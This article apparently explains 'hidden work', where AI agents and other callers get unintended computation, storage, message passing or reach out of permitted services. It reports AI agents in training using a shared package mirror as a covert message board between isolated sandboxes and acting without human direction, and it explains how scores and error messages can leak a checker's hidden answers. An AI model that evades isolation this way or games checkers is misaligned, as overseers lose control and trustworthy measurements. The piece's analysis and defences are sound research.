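# How AI agents can get hidden work out of tools and services they are allowed to use

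## What counts as hidden work, and how does it differ from a break-in?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, using each result to produce its next request, until it finishes or runs out of time. Companies use agents to write software, search records and test other programs. Nearly everything an agent does beyond producing text passes through services that other people run, and a caller can often get more out of a service than its owner meant to offer. *Hidden work* is computation, storage, message passing or access that a service provides for a purpose its owner did not intend.

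The idea of hidden work predates language models. In 2001, *Parasitic computing*, by the physicist Albert-László Barabási and colleagues, showed that one machine could get web servers to compute for it "merely by engaging them in standard communication". In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI turned a service for installing software into a message board. They used credentials the company had given them and did it "without exploiting a vulnerability", as OpenAI wrote in its technical report. Both cases are harder to describe than a break-in because the services accepted the requests and nothing malfunctioned.

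### A coding agent and its surroundings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as one or more generative AI models and the "scaffolding software" that gives them tools. Suppose a company gives an agent a broken program to repair. The agent may install software packages, run the program's tests, and submit its answer to a checker, which returns "pass" or "fail". The model only writes text. The scaffolding finds a structured request in that text, sends it to the right program, and returns the result to the model.

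*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the term *tool call* to any request from a model that causes an outside system to "read, write, compute, transmit, transform, retrieve, or act on information". This deliberately includes reads that look harmless, because a read also needs somebody's permission. The paper also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

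The coding agent works inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what its code can read, change or reach. Most programs depend on packages that other people wrote, so a completely sealed sandbox would be of little use, and engineers leave an opening. In OpenAI's research environment, agents could have a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. The installer fetched packages from an internal mirror (a local copy of the public collections) so that sandboxes would not have to contact the public internet themselves.

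A mirror that several sandboxes can reach is a *shared service*. An engineer can isolate each sandbox from the others and still connect them all to the same mirror. OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but they shared the mirror.

### What a caller can get out of a service

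Computation is the least obvious of the four. If someone uses a bank's counting machine to total a jar of coins, then takes the coins home without depositing any, the bank has done a sum for free. The checker in the example also does arithmetic each time it compares a submission with the right answer, and the agent receives the result.

Storage is a simpler case. An agent can leave files in a service that it is allowed to use but that is meant for something else. For example, a package service that accepts uploads will keep a file even if it isn't a package anybody wants to install.

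To pass a message, one party has to change something that another can observe, and even a small change is enough. For example, relatives used to agree that one unanswered ring of the telephone meant "home safely", and the telephone company carried that message without charging for it. In computing, a stored file becomes a message as soon as a second sandbox can see it, so the same service often provides both storage and message passing.

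Reach means using a service to get to a system that the caller can't connect to directly, much as a visitor without a key might ask a receptionist to fetch an envelope from a locked office. OpenAI's mirror, for example, had internet access solely to download packages, while many of the sandboxes it served had no internet access.

### Three questions to ask of a case

Distinguishing hidden work from a break-in requires checking whether the service's access rules allowed the request, whether the request depended on a software flaw, and whether the result served a purpose the owner had not agreed to.

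A *permitted interaction* is a request that the rules allow and that exploits no flaw. It counts as hidden work when it also serves a purpose outside the owner's agreement. Four invented cases, all involving the coding agent and its package mirror, show how these definitions apply.

| Case | Rules allow it? | Flaw needed? | Purpose outside the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use: the agent installs a date-handling library and the tests pass | Yes | No | No |
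| Hidden work: the agent uploads its working notes as if they were a package, so that a later run can continue from them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain overuse: the agent reinstalls every package before each of four thousand test runs, and the mirror slows down for everyone | Yes | No | No |
| Break-in: the agent sends a request that triggers a bug and gains administrator rights | No | Yes | Yes |

The three answers are rightly the same for ordinary use and overuse, which differ only in amount. A limit on the number of requests deals with overuse, but it would not stop the notes, because they took only one upload.

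Security catalogues have included similar categories for years. MITRE's *CAPEC-212*, an entry in a public list of attack patterns, describes an adversary who uses a legitimate capability, unaltered, in a way its makers did not intend, often by overusing it. The related category in MITRE's *CAPEC-210* ranges from depleting a resource to running arbitrary code on the target. OWASP's *Automated Threat*, from a non-profit that works on software security, is closer to the distinction needed here because it covers the misuse of inherent functionality, with "almost no focus on implementation bugs". But MITRE's entries require an adversary and OWASP's require a harmful event, whereas the agent that saved its notes was not working for an adversary and may have used only a few kilobytes of the company's storage.

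Some cases are hard to classify. If an agent finds a stranger's password on a public web page and logs in with it, no software has failed, but the agent wasn't allowed to use that account, so the case counts as a break-in. Careless configuration is harder. A mirror that lets every sandbox write where every other sandbox can read may be working exactly as its manual describes. One reasonable approach is to count something as a software flaw only if the software's maker would fix it as a bug, and to treat an overly permissive setting as part of the access rules, even if the owner later regrets it.

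The third question will cause the most argument, since owners seldom write down what a service is for.

### Why access rules miss it

Surapani and colleagues distinguish three jobs that stand between a request and a service. Authentication establishes who is calling, authorization decides whether that caller may do this particular thing, and access control expresses and enforces that decision. The uploaded notes pass through all three because the credential is genuine and the agent is allowed to upload. No step has failed, so nothing raises an alarm.

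A permission usually specifies who can perform an operation, but not for what reason. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes this gap in terms of scopes, the standing permissions attached to a credential. A scope defines what an integration is allowed to do at any time, regardless of what the current request requires. In the paper's example, an agent has permission both to read records and to export them in bulk, because the organization needs each for some workflow. A user then asks for a summary of recent records. A bulk export would pass the ordinary check, even though the request gives no reason for one.

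Their remedy is to derive a short-lived certificate from each user request and to let it narrow the standing permissions, never widen them. They write the rule as

$$\mathcal{P}_{session}(u) \preceq \mathcal{P}_{static}(a),$$

where *u* is the user's request, *a* is the integration that holds the standing permissions, and the symbol between the two policies means "no more permissive than". In their end-to-end trials with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion. The system did still accept between 9 and 27 percent of unsafe authority, all of it as drafts that it did not execute, and Zhu and Wang name the precision of the certificates as the main remaining bottleneck.

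This would stop the notes if the repair job needed only downloads, because the upload tool would disappear from the agent's list. If a task does need uploads, an upload whose name or contents also carry a message would probably look justified. Zhu and Wang exclude unrelated side channels from their threat model. They also assume that each tool's declared effects cover its real ones, but hidden work largely involves effects that nobody declared.

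American computer-crime law has a similar gap, which the Supreme Court left deliberately in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had used his own valid credentials to search a licence-plate database for money, knowing that department policy forbade personal use. The Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It read the statute as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system, whatever their motive. The dissent would have asked whether he had proper grounds for the search, which is close to the third question above. The majority also noted that his search had not impaired the data or harmed the database.

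Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions of a security incident in the federal information-security law and in NIST's incident guidance are a poor fit for an authorized agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of comments from companies and researchers.

### The case for unexpected use

Many people would object that the owner's intentions should not matter so much. The web grew through uses that site owners had not planned and sometimes disliked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla, the research organization EleutherAI and others made a similar argument in a brief for a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI browser assistant shopped on Amazon for its users. They argued that Congress wrote the anti-hacking law to stop break-ins, and that stretching it further would give companies "veto power" over how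 the public uses openly available pages.

A district court had sided with Amazon in March 2026. According to the JOLT Digest, the court treated the user's consent and the platform's authorization as separate, and found that Amazon had withdrawn its authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4, reasoning that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" and not Perplexity. The win is narrow because, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, the judges did not decide whether the access was authorized.

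The ethical version of the objection goes back to the 2001 experiment, whose researchers compared their borrowing of other people's servers to using the toilet at a McDonald's without buying food, as Techdirt's *Stealth (Or Parasitic) Computing* reported at the time. Barger (2009), in *Ethics of "Parasitic Computing"*, argues that such borrowing should be judged by the harm it does, and that a shared internet calls for a revised idea of what owners are entitled to. In an engineering version of the objection, OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that hidden efficiencies and shortcuts "can even be the desired behavior for intelligent agents", which makes the boundary difficult to draw in training.

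Much of this seems right, which is a good reason not to treat "hidden work" as a synonym for wrongdoing. The term describes a mismatch between what a service did and what its owner had agreed to. An owner who learns of the uploaded notes might not mind, or might like the idea and provide a folder for them, which would make the next upload ordinary use.

Barger's harm standard works less well inside a sandbox than on the open web. A public website exists to answer strangers, and a little extra load is most of what its owner stands to lose. The owner of a set of sandboxes usually wants to keep them separate. If a test is supposed to measure what one agent can do alone, a note of a few bytes from another agent can spoil the measurement without affecting the mirror's bills or performance. An owner who checked only those would conclude that no harm had occurred. So the line has to be based on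 what the owner set the service up to do and to prevent, and owners who want to rely on it would do well to state both in advance.

### Whose idea was it?

Two agents can send the same upload for different reasons. One agent read a web page where an attacker had planted instructions, and its model followed them, which is called *prompt injection*. The other agent could not finish its task by the expected route, so its model came up with another, and no attacker was involved.

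NIST's request for information lists uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens security as a separate risk from attacks through hostile data and models with deliberately planted backdoors. An uncompromised model can threaten security through specification gaming, for instance, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its author did not want. Zhu and Wang likewise list "benign model error" alongside various attackers. The OWASP list of agent risks, as Microsoft summarises it, separates the hijacking of an agent's goals from the misuse of legitimate tools, but the entry on tool misuse covers both manipulated agents and agents that merely had ambiguous instructions.

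The three questions have the same answers for both uploads, because they concern the request and the service. The fix differs. If an instruction was injected, somebody has to find the page that contained it and keep such text from directing the agent. If nobody injected anything, the cause lies in the task, the training or the permissions, and searching for an intruder won't find one. OpenAI said its own agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

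The mirror's log may not show which of the two happened. An investigator also has to look at what the model read before it made the request, and even that evidence can be mixed. On OpenAI's message board, agents picked up goals from notes that other agents had left, and did not consistently distrust those notes. An agent could therefore be following an instruction from outside its task even if no outsider had interfered with it.

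## How can a service that only checks messages be made to compute?

Every computer that receives a message over the internet checks whether it arrived intact, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. In *parasitic computing*, the sender chooses messages so that this arithmetic also solves a problem for the sender. Barabási demonstrated it in August 2001 at the University of Notre Dame with another physicist, Hawoong Jeong, and the computer scientists Vincent Freeh and Jay Brockman.

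### What the check is for

Web traffic has long used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a set of rules for exchanging data reliably. Noise on a line or a faulty router can turn a 0 into a 1. To catch such damage, the sender treats the message as a list of 16-bit numbers, adds them up, flips every bit of the total, and puts the result, called the *checksum*, in the message's header. The receiver adds up the same numbers and the checksum. A number plus its flipped version always gives all ones, so any other total means something changed.

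A four-bit example shows how the check works. Suppose the numbers in a message add up to 0110. The sender flips each bit to get 1001, and the receiver computes 0110 + 1001 = 1111. If damage on the way changes the first total to 0111, the receiver no longer gets 1111 and discards the message without notifying the sender. An ordinary sender sends the message again when it receives no acknowledgement.

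A message that passes the checksum test goes up to the web server. HTTP, the set of rules the server follows, requires it to answer even a request that makes no sense, usually with an error message. A remote sender can therefore tell whether the addition came to all ones, because only that total brings a reply. In *Computing with the TCP checksum*, Freeh reduces the borrowed operation to one question, "is *a* + *b* equal to *c*?", where the sender chooses all three numbers.

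### A puzzle small enough to do by hand

The researchers used that question to test answers to a logic puzzle. A *satisfiability problem* gives a formula whose variables can each be true (1) or false (0), and the task is to find settings that make the whole formula true. Take

$$(x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_3 \text{ AND } x_4).$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two variables is true. Four variables allow 16 settings.

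Addition can replace both XOR and AND. Adding two variables as numbers gives 00, 01 or 10 in binary. XOR is true exactly when the sum is 01, and AND is true exactly when it is 10. So the formula is true when the first pair adds up to 01 and the second pair to 10.

To test both pairs in one go, the sender writes $x_1$ and $x_3$ into one number and $x_2$ and $x_4$ into another, with a zero in front of each variable. The zero leaves room for the sum, so a pair that adds up to 10 doesn't spill into its neighbour. A correct candidate now makes the two numbers add up to 0110. The sender flips this to 1001 and puts that same checksum on all 16 messages. Four of them look like this:

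| $x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4$ | First number | Second number | Their sum | Sum plus 1001 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 | 0101 | 0001 | 0110 | 1111 | Reply |
| 0 1 1 1 | 0001 | 0101 | 0110 | 1111 | Reply |
| 1 1 1 1 | 0101 | 0101 | 1010 | 0100 | Silence |
| 1 0 1 0 | 0101 | 0000 | 0101 | 1110 | Silence |

When a total overflows, TCP's arithmetic adds the extra 1 back at the right-hand end, which is why the third row gives 0100. The other 12 candidates fail, so 2 of the 16 pass.

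Normally, a sender computes a message's checksum from its contents. Here the sender computed it from the formula alone, before looking at any candidate, and then attached it to contents that mostly don't match it. The receiver runs its usual test for damage, and a message fails exactly when its candidate is wrong.

### The version that went out over the internet

The published example has 16 variables in eight pairs, which exactly fill two 16-bit numbers, and $2^{16}$ = 65,536 candidates. An ordinary desktop computer sent the messages to web servers in North America, Europe and Asia. The scheme worked as designed: wrong candidates got no reply, and right ones got an error message because the web server could not interpret the request.

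The checksum printed in the paper corresponds to five XOR pairs and three AND pairs. Each XOR pair has two solutions and each AND pair has one, so $2^5$ = 32 candidates should pass. Science News reported at the time that only one candidate was valid, which can't be right for a formula with any XOR pair.

A person could write down all 32 solutions to this formula without any search, because no variable appears in more than one pair. Hard satisfiability problems use the same variables in many clauses, and usually join the variables within each clause with OR. OR is awkward to test with a checksum because the binary totals 01 and 10 both make it true, and a single checksum can test for only one total. The researchers said they had picked the simpler case to illustrate the coding, and that the method extends to 3-SAT, the standard hard version with three variables in each clause.

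Trying every candidate is also a slow way to solve such a problem. Brute force takes work that grows as $2^n$ for *n* variables, while the paper cited an algorithm whose work grows as $1.33^n$. At 16 variables that is 65,536 steps against about 96, leaving aside how long each step takes. AI models have since improved on both, finding subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT in October 2026, including one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

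### Why silence is ambiguous

A reply is strong evidence that a candidate is correct. Damage in transit could in theory turn a wrong candidate into one that passes, but Freeh calls this all but impossible in practice, and the sender can always check for itself any candidate that gets a reply. Silence is much weaker evidence that a candidate is wrong, because a crowded network may have dropped the message, damage may have made a correct candidate fail, or the reply may still be on its way.

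Ordinary TCP software resends lost data until an acknowledgement arrives. A parasitic sender loses this protection because it has to bypass that software, which would otherwise fill in a checksum that matches the data. To measure the effect, the Notre Dame team repeatedly sent a correct solution to several hosts on three continents and counted the missing replies. The loss rate ranged from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 17,000.

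The obvious remedy is to resend every candidate that gets no reply. If losses are independent and the chance of losing a correct answer is *p*, the chance of losing it *n* times in a row is $p^n$, so a second attempt cuts a loss rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The real improvement is probably smaller, because congestion tends to last a while. Resending also nearly doubles the traffic, to 131,040 messages, because only 32 candidates bring a reply the first time and the sender has to repeat the other 65,504.

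Freeh describes a neater method, which is to ask the opposite question as well. Exactly one of the two should get a reply, so if neither does, a message was lost. This works only for some questions, because a checksum can't always express the opposite.

How much a lost reply matters depends on what the sender wants to know. A sender looking for any one of the 32 solutions can miss several and still find one. But if a formula has no solution, the only evidence is that no reply arrives, and repeating the messages any number of times cannot prove that no solution exists.

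Slow networks also make the method less reliable, because the sender has to stop waiting for a reply at some point. *Revisiting Parasitic Computing* (Oise, Nwabuokei and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with more than 6,000 packets sent within a single machine and over a local network. Accuracy was over 94 percent when a round trip took less than 30 milliseconds, and under 70 percent when it took more than 100. It is plausible that accuracy falls as delays grow, but the percentages deserve little weight, because the team removed unacknowledged packets before analysing the rest, and in this method a missing acknowledgement means "no".

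### When borrowing pays

The Notre Dame team got other people's computers to test 65,536 candidates, but it would have spent less effort testing them itself.

Suppose the sender has *N* candidates, and testing one at home costs *w* in processor time. To have a server test it instead, the sender must prepare a message, send it, and deal with the reply or the wait. Call those costs *p*, *s* and *r* (this *p* is a cost, no longer a probability), and let *k* be the average number of times each question goes out. Borrowing saves effort only if *Nw* is greater than *Nk*(*p* + *s* + *r*), which simplifies to

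$$w > k\,(p + s + r).$$

This break-even condition requires the work saved to exceed the work of preparing, sending and receiving the messages. It doesn't depend on *N* or the number of servers, so a sender that does more work than it saves on one message can't fix this by sending more messages or using more servers.

The checksum fails the condition by a wide margin. For the sender, *w* is a short addition and a comparison. According to the 2001 paper, sending and receiving takes hundreds of machine cycles, and Freeh estimates that the overhead is several hundred times the benefit. Preparing the message can use up the gain by itself, because the sender still has to compute a checksum over the header. A standard TCP header is ten 16-bit numbers long, while the candidate is only two. Freeh concludes that the technique offloads no work. He also thinks it requires too much computation from the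 sender to be an effective way of overloading a server.

A year after the experiment, Kohring tried to reduce the overhead in *Implicit Simulations using Messaging Protocols*. He used ping messages, which engineers send to check whether a machine is reachable. A ping needs no connection, so it takes at most two messages, one out and one back, compared with the six he counted for each step of the web-server method. His largest test was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. It had 100,000 cells and used 100,000 internet devices. His laboratory's connection could barely sustain 200 messages a second, so one update of the grid took nearly 2,000 seconds. A conventional program on one computer did it in less than half a second. The large runs usually ended after two updates because by then the grid had drifted too far from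 the correct one.

Kohring came much closer with a simulated neural network of 512 neurons, which ran only about seven times slower than the same model on one processor. Each message now carried a sum of about 500 numbers, whereas the Game of Life had needed only a cell and its neighbours. He had also picked out printers, routers and switches that answer a ping without first validating its checksum. Such a device computes a new checksum for its reply, and the sender can read the whole sum from it instead of just a yes or no. Kohring admits that skipping the validation is, strictly speaking, incorrect. His best result therefore probably depended on a software flaw, in the sense of something the maker would fix as a bug. The 2001 experiment didn't, since its web servers followed the standards.

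With a checksum, longer messages would probably not close the remaining gap, because the work saved grows only as fast as the work of preparing the request. To have 500 numbers added up, the sender must first write 500 numbers into a message, and in the neural network it also had to give each one the right sign. Kohring hoped that network speeds would keep rising faster than processor speeds, but a faster network lowers *s* and does not change *p*. He also considered the experiment a success because the network was so slow that his computer could run other programs while it waited between messages.

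A service easily meets the condition when a short request triggers a long calculation with a short answer. The 2001 paper suggested HTTP or encryption as candidates but did not test either. Freeh doubts that a cleverer design could get more out of the TCP checksum, but he reports a common belief that another internet protocol might be worth exploiting.

eWeek's *GeekSpeak* (2002) describes an existing example, a nearly invisible frame in a web page whose script made visitors' browsers calculate for the page's owner. An hour-long test on a public site yielded only 40 million floating-point operations, which a desktop processor of the time could do in a small fraction of a second. But the owner sent each visitor only one script, and that script could have specified any amount of arithmetic, because a browser carries out instructions that the page supplies. Services that open web pages on request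 can also carry out these instructions.

A coding agent's tools can also pass. A one-line change may trigger twenty minutes of tests that return a single word. The value of *w* also depends on the caller: an agent whose sandbox has one slow processor has more to gain from a fast test server than an engineer with a rack of machines. If a checker holds an answer key that the agent has never seen, no amount of computing in the sandbox can replace the key, and the value of a reply depends on how much it reveals about the key.

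### From one puzzle to any program

In 2002, students at the University of Applied Sciences in Bern extended the idea from one kind of puzzle to a programmable virtual machine, a computer imitated in software. Users can write a program for each problem instead of designing a new set of messages.

Addition and comparison are enough to build a general computer. To compute AND, the sender asks whether *x* + *y* equals 2. To compute NOT, it asks whether *x* + 0 equals 0, which brings a reply only when *x* is 0. Every other logical function can be built from AND and NOT, and logical functions are enough to build arithmetic. The Notre Dame paper had already pointed out that the checksum could serve as a basis for any logical function.

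Most of any computer built on checksums stays with the sender, however. A checksum leaves nothing on the server that a later message could use, so the sender has to store the program and the data and decide what happens next. Even adding two unknown numbers takes several messages. The sum of two four-bit numbers can have any of 31 values, and each message tests only one of them, so the sender must either try them in turn or work bit by bit.

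The puzzle's 65,536 candidates were independent, so the sender could post them all without waiting for answers. In most programs, one step needs the result of the step before, so the sender has to wait. At a tenth of a second per round trip, a chain of a million such steps would take about 28 hours. A general machine can therefore compute more kinds of thing than the original experiment could, but it is even further from saving the sender work.

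### Can anyone stop it?

Barabási and his colleagues wrote that it is "technically impossible to stop a user from launching" a parasitic computation. They argued that the method relies on functions every connected computer needs, so a server that changed or disabled them could no longer communicate.

The internet standard reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *TCP Checksum* makes the check compulsory: "The sender MUST generate it and the receiver MUST check it." The server has to do the addition to check the checksum, so it has already done the hidden computation by the time anyone could tell a puzzle from a damaged web request. A sender using this method breaks its own duty under the standard with almost every message. The interaction still counts as permitted on the server's side, because a public web server accepts messages from anyone and the method doesn't depend on a flaw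 in the server.

But an owner who can't remove the check can still detect the misuse and block the sender, while serving everybody else. The paper cites a measurement that about 1 in 1,000 TCP messages normally fails the checksum. In the 16-variable example, one machine would send 65,536 messages, and 65,504 of them, more than 99.9 percent, would fail. According to Science News, three other people at Notre Dame, Aaron Walters, Tom Slabach and Curt Freeland, wrote detection rules that catch this kind of parasite.

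Somebody has to turn such rules on. Russ (2019) explained on the Snort mailing list that the intrusion-detection program counts bad checksums but raises no alert for them, because they also occur in normal traffic.

The claim is even weaker at the sender's end. Freeh's version needs network access that bypasses the computer's own TCP software, and he notes that only privileged users can open it. Whoever administers the sending computer can therefore prevent this version by withholding the privilege. This did not protect the web servers in 2001, because the researchers ran their own machine, but it does help a company that runs agents in sandboxes, because the company administers the sending computer.

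Jeong made a more modest claim to Science News. He accepted that owners can detect a particular version, but thought it impossible to protect a connected computer against every technique. This seems right, since any service that answers some requests differently from others has done some work that the caller can use. But owners can control how much work a single request can set off. A TCP checksum takes only a few additions, so hardly anyone would need to defend against this use of it.

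## How much can be learned from error messages, scores and retries?

An *oracle* is a service whose replies reveal whether a submitted guess is right, or how close it is. The web servers in the checksum experiment were the simplest kind of oracle, because they either replied to a message or didn't. The coding agent's checker is a more valuable oracle if it holds a hidden answer key. How much of that key the agent can recover depends on how many replies it gets and how many different replies are possible.

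### The counting rule

Suppose the caller can tell *k* different replies apart. One reply then carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Over *n* replies the caller sees one of at most $k^n$ sequences, so together they carry at most

$$n \log_2 k \text{ bits}.$$

Finding one secret number among 65,536 takes 16 bits, because 65,536 is $2^{16}$. The effort depends heavily on what the service sends back.

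| Reply to each guess | Possible replies | Most bits per reply | Guesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong" | 2 | 1 | About 32,768 on average |
| "Higher" or "not higher" | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| The correct value | 65,536 | 16 | 1 |

If a service answers each guess at a hidden number with "higher" or "not higher", the caller can halve the remaining range each time by guessing its middle. If it answers only "right" or "wrong", the caller has to try the numbers one by one. Both services have two possible replies, so each reply can reveal at most one bit. But the caller can nearly always predict "wrong", so the first reply from the second service reveals only about 0.00027 bits on average. The ceiling therefore limits how much a reply can leak, but the actual leak can be much smaller.

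Test programs often behave as the last row describes. An error such as "expected 4,096, got 4,095" reveals the hidden value after one wrong answer.

### The program that printed primes by failing

Error messages are free text, so *k* can be very large. In 1994 Erwin Unruh showed the C++ standards committee a program that did not compile but produced error messages containing prime numbers, as Modernes C++'s *Template Metaprogramming* recounts.

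The program used templates, which are patterns with a gap that the compiler fills with a type or a number. A template can refer to itself with a smaller number, so to process 30, Unruh's compiler first had to process 29, and so on down to 2. For each number, it tested the smaller numbers as divisors and recorded 1 for a prime and 0 for anything else. The program then used a conversion that C++ allowed for 0 but not for 1, so every prime caused an error whose message included the number. The compiler did all the arithmetic while trying to compile the program, which never ran.

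Böhme and Manthey, at the University of Lübeck, later proved that a C++ compiler can compute anything that any program can compute, given enough time and memory. In their smallest example, the compiler adds 2 to 1 and gives the answer in an error message, as a type nested three deep. Real compilers limit the nesting, which keeps such computations finite.

A compiler that rejects an invalid program and prints the reason is working correctly, so getting primes this way needs no software flaw. It also leaks no secret, since anyone can work out the primes. The counting rule limits how much a caller can learn about something only the service knows, but not how much computing the service does along the way. Böhme and Manthey point out that even if the compiler printed only the word "error", it would still have to compute the result internally. Shorter messages therefore help protect an answer key,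 but an owner who wants to stop callers from running their own computations has to limit time or depth instead.

### How a leaderboard leaks its answers

A score reveals more than a bare "wrong" but less than a full error message. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, typically publishes test examples but withholds the correct answers, called labels. Entrants submit guesses, and a public leaderboard shows how well each has done so far. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed what happens when entrants can do this repeatedly.

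The leak can happen without bad intent. An entrant who keeps every change that raises the public score will keep some that only happen to suit these examples, so the score will overstate the method's real quality.

Blum and Hardt simulated an entrant who never looks at the examples. The entrant submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each kept submission matches the hidden labels used for scoring slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. In the simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The combined submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

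With *t* submissions and *m* hidden labels, the false advantage grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{t/m}$. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places. Much coarser rounding would not have solved the problem, because the proof still holds when the organiser rounds to the nearest $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 0.016 here.

Some competitions ask for probabilities and score them by *log-loss*. For each example, the scorer computes minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the entrant gave to the correct label, then averages the results. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed that one such score can reveal several labels. His illustration has two examples, A and B, and three categories. The entrant gives the categories probabilities of $e^{-2}$, $e^{-1}$ and the remainder for A, and $e^{-8}$, $e^{-4}$ and the remainder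 for B. The score depends on the true categories as follows.

| | B is category 1 | B is category 2 | B is category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is category 1** | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| **A is category 2** | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| **A is category 3** | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine scores differ, so a score of 3.00 means that A belongs to category 1 and B to category 2.

Whitehill used scores to work out the hidden test labels, without training a classifier, in the first stage of a 2017 competition on cervical cancer screening. The test set had 512 images in three categories. After 98 scores he had all 512 labels and a perfect log-loss, which put him 4th of 848 on the leaderboard. The labels contain 512 × $\log_2 3$, or about 812 bits, so each score gave him a little over 8 bits on average. Kaggle allowed only five submissions a day, so the work took about 20 days. If he had learned only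 whether all 512 labels were right, he would have had up to $3^{512}$ combinations to try.

The precision of the scores limited how many labels he could extract at once. Six labels have 729 possible combinations, and each combination has to produce a score he could tell apart from the others. Seven labels have 2,187 combinations, and he never found a set of guesses that kept their scores far enough apart.

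The final ranking used a larger test set. Whitehill had learned the labels for only a quarter of it, and he dropped to 225th. Kaggle had meant the first stage mainly to show entrants how they were doing, so no prize depended on it. Fresh test data can therefore protect a final result even after the practice answers have leaked, provided nobody has received scores on the fresh data.

### Reporting only clear improvements

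Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the scores. The organiser chooses a margin, η, and compares each submission's loss with the best loss on display. If the new loss is lower by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old loss. With a margin of 0.01 and a best loss of 0.30, a submission with a loss of 0.295 changes nothing, while one with a loss of 0.284 changes the displayed loss to 0.28.

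The proof that this works is an application of the counting rule. Losses lie between 0 and 1 and every change lowers the display by roughly the margin or more, so only about 1/η changes can ever happen. Somebody who knew when each change occurred and what the new value was could reconstruct every reply. For *t* submissions, that takes at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\eta} + 2\right)\log_2\!\left(\tfrac{4t}{\eta}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

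With a margin of 0.01, a leaderboard can release at most about 1,900 bits over a thousand submissions and about 2,900 over a million. A leaderboard that showed every score, rounded to 0.01, could release more than 6,600 bits over a thousand submissions and 6.6 million over a million.

With a suitable margin, the Ladder guarantees with high probability that the displayed loss differs from the true loss of the best submission so far by no more than a constant times

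$$\left(\frac{\log(tm)}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This guarantee holds even if the entrant chooses every submission after studying all the earlier replies. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can push the error below the order of $\sqrt{\log t / m}$, so there is some room for improvement, but not much. The guarantee covers only the best submission. An entrant whose latest attempt was slightly worse or slightly better than their previous best learns nothing about that attempt. The guarantee also does not ensure that every label stays secret.

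The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest entrants. Blum and Hardt recomputed the rankings of a real Kaggle competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin with a statistical test. Only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result is better evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that competitions badly need it.

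One entrant with many accounts can weaken the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company may run hundreds of copies of an agent on the same task. If the copies can share what they learn, a checker that treats each as a separate entrant has the same problem as a leaderboard where one person has hundreds of accounts. Blum and Hardt's alternative is to run one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, which avoids relying on accounts.

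These results come from people and simulations. They show how much a score can reveal to a caller who tries to exploit it, but not how often AI agents do so.

### One request that becomes 27

A caller can also get more replies by repeating a request, and software often does this automatically. Suppose the coding agent's scaffolding tries a failing tool call up to three times. Each try goes through a software library that also makes up to three attempts, and each of those goes through a gateway that tries to reach the package mirror up to three times. If the mirror is down, a single tool call produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

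Three attempts is a realistic number, since it is the default in Amazon's software kit for Kotlin, according to AWS's *Retries*. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example in which four attempts at each of three layers produce 64 attempts in total. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives a total of 243 for three attempts at each of five layers. An agent can add another layer, because the model may retry after reading the final error. Five such retries would turn 27 requests into 162.

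The agent receives one failure message for all 27 requests, so the extra requests add to the mirror's work without giving the agent more information. This is overuse as defined earlier, because every request is still meant to install a package, but it can do more damage than many cases of hidden work. Google describes a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later on top of the new requests. There are 200 retries the next second and 300 the second after that, and the service may eventually crash and pass its load to its neighbours.

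Amazon usually advises retrying at only one layer. Google also recommends error codes that separate temporary failures from permanent ones, so that a client doesn't retry a malformed request.

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop in an agent's run as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same reply, and treats the repeated step as adding no new information. In its example, a small model counting clusters of servers on a grid ran the same search three times and kept getting the same server because it had not marked that server.

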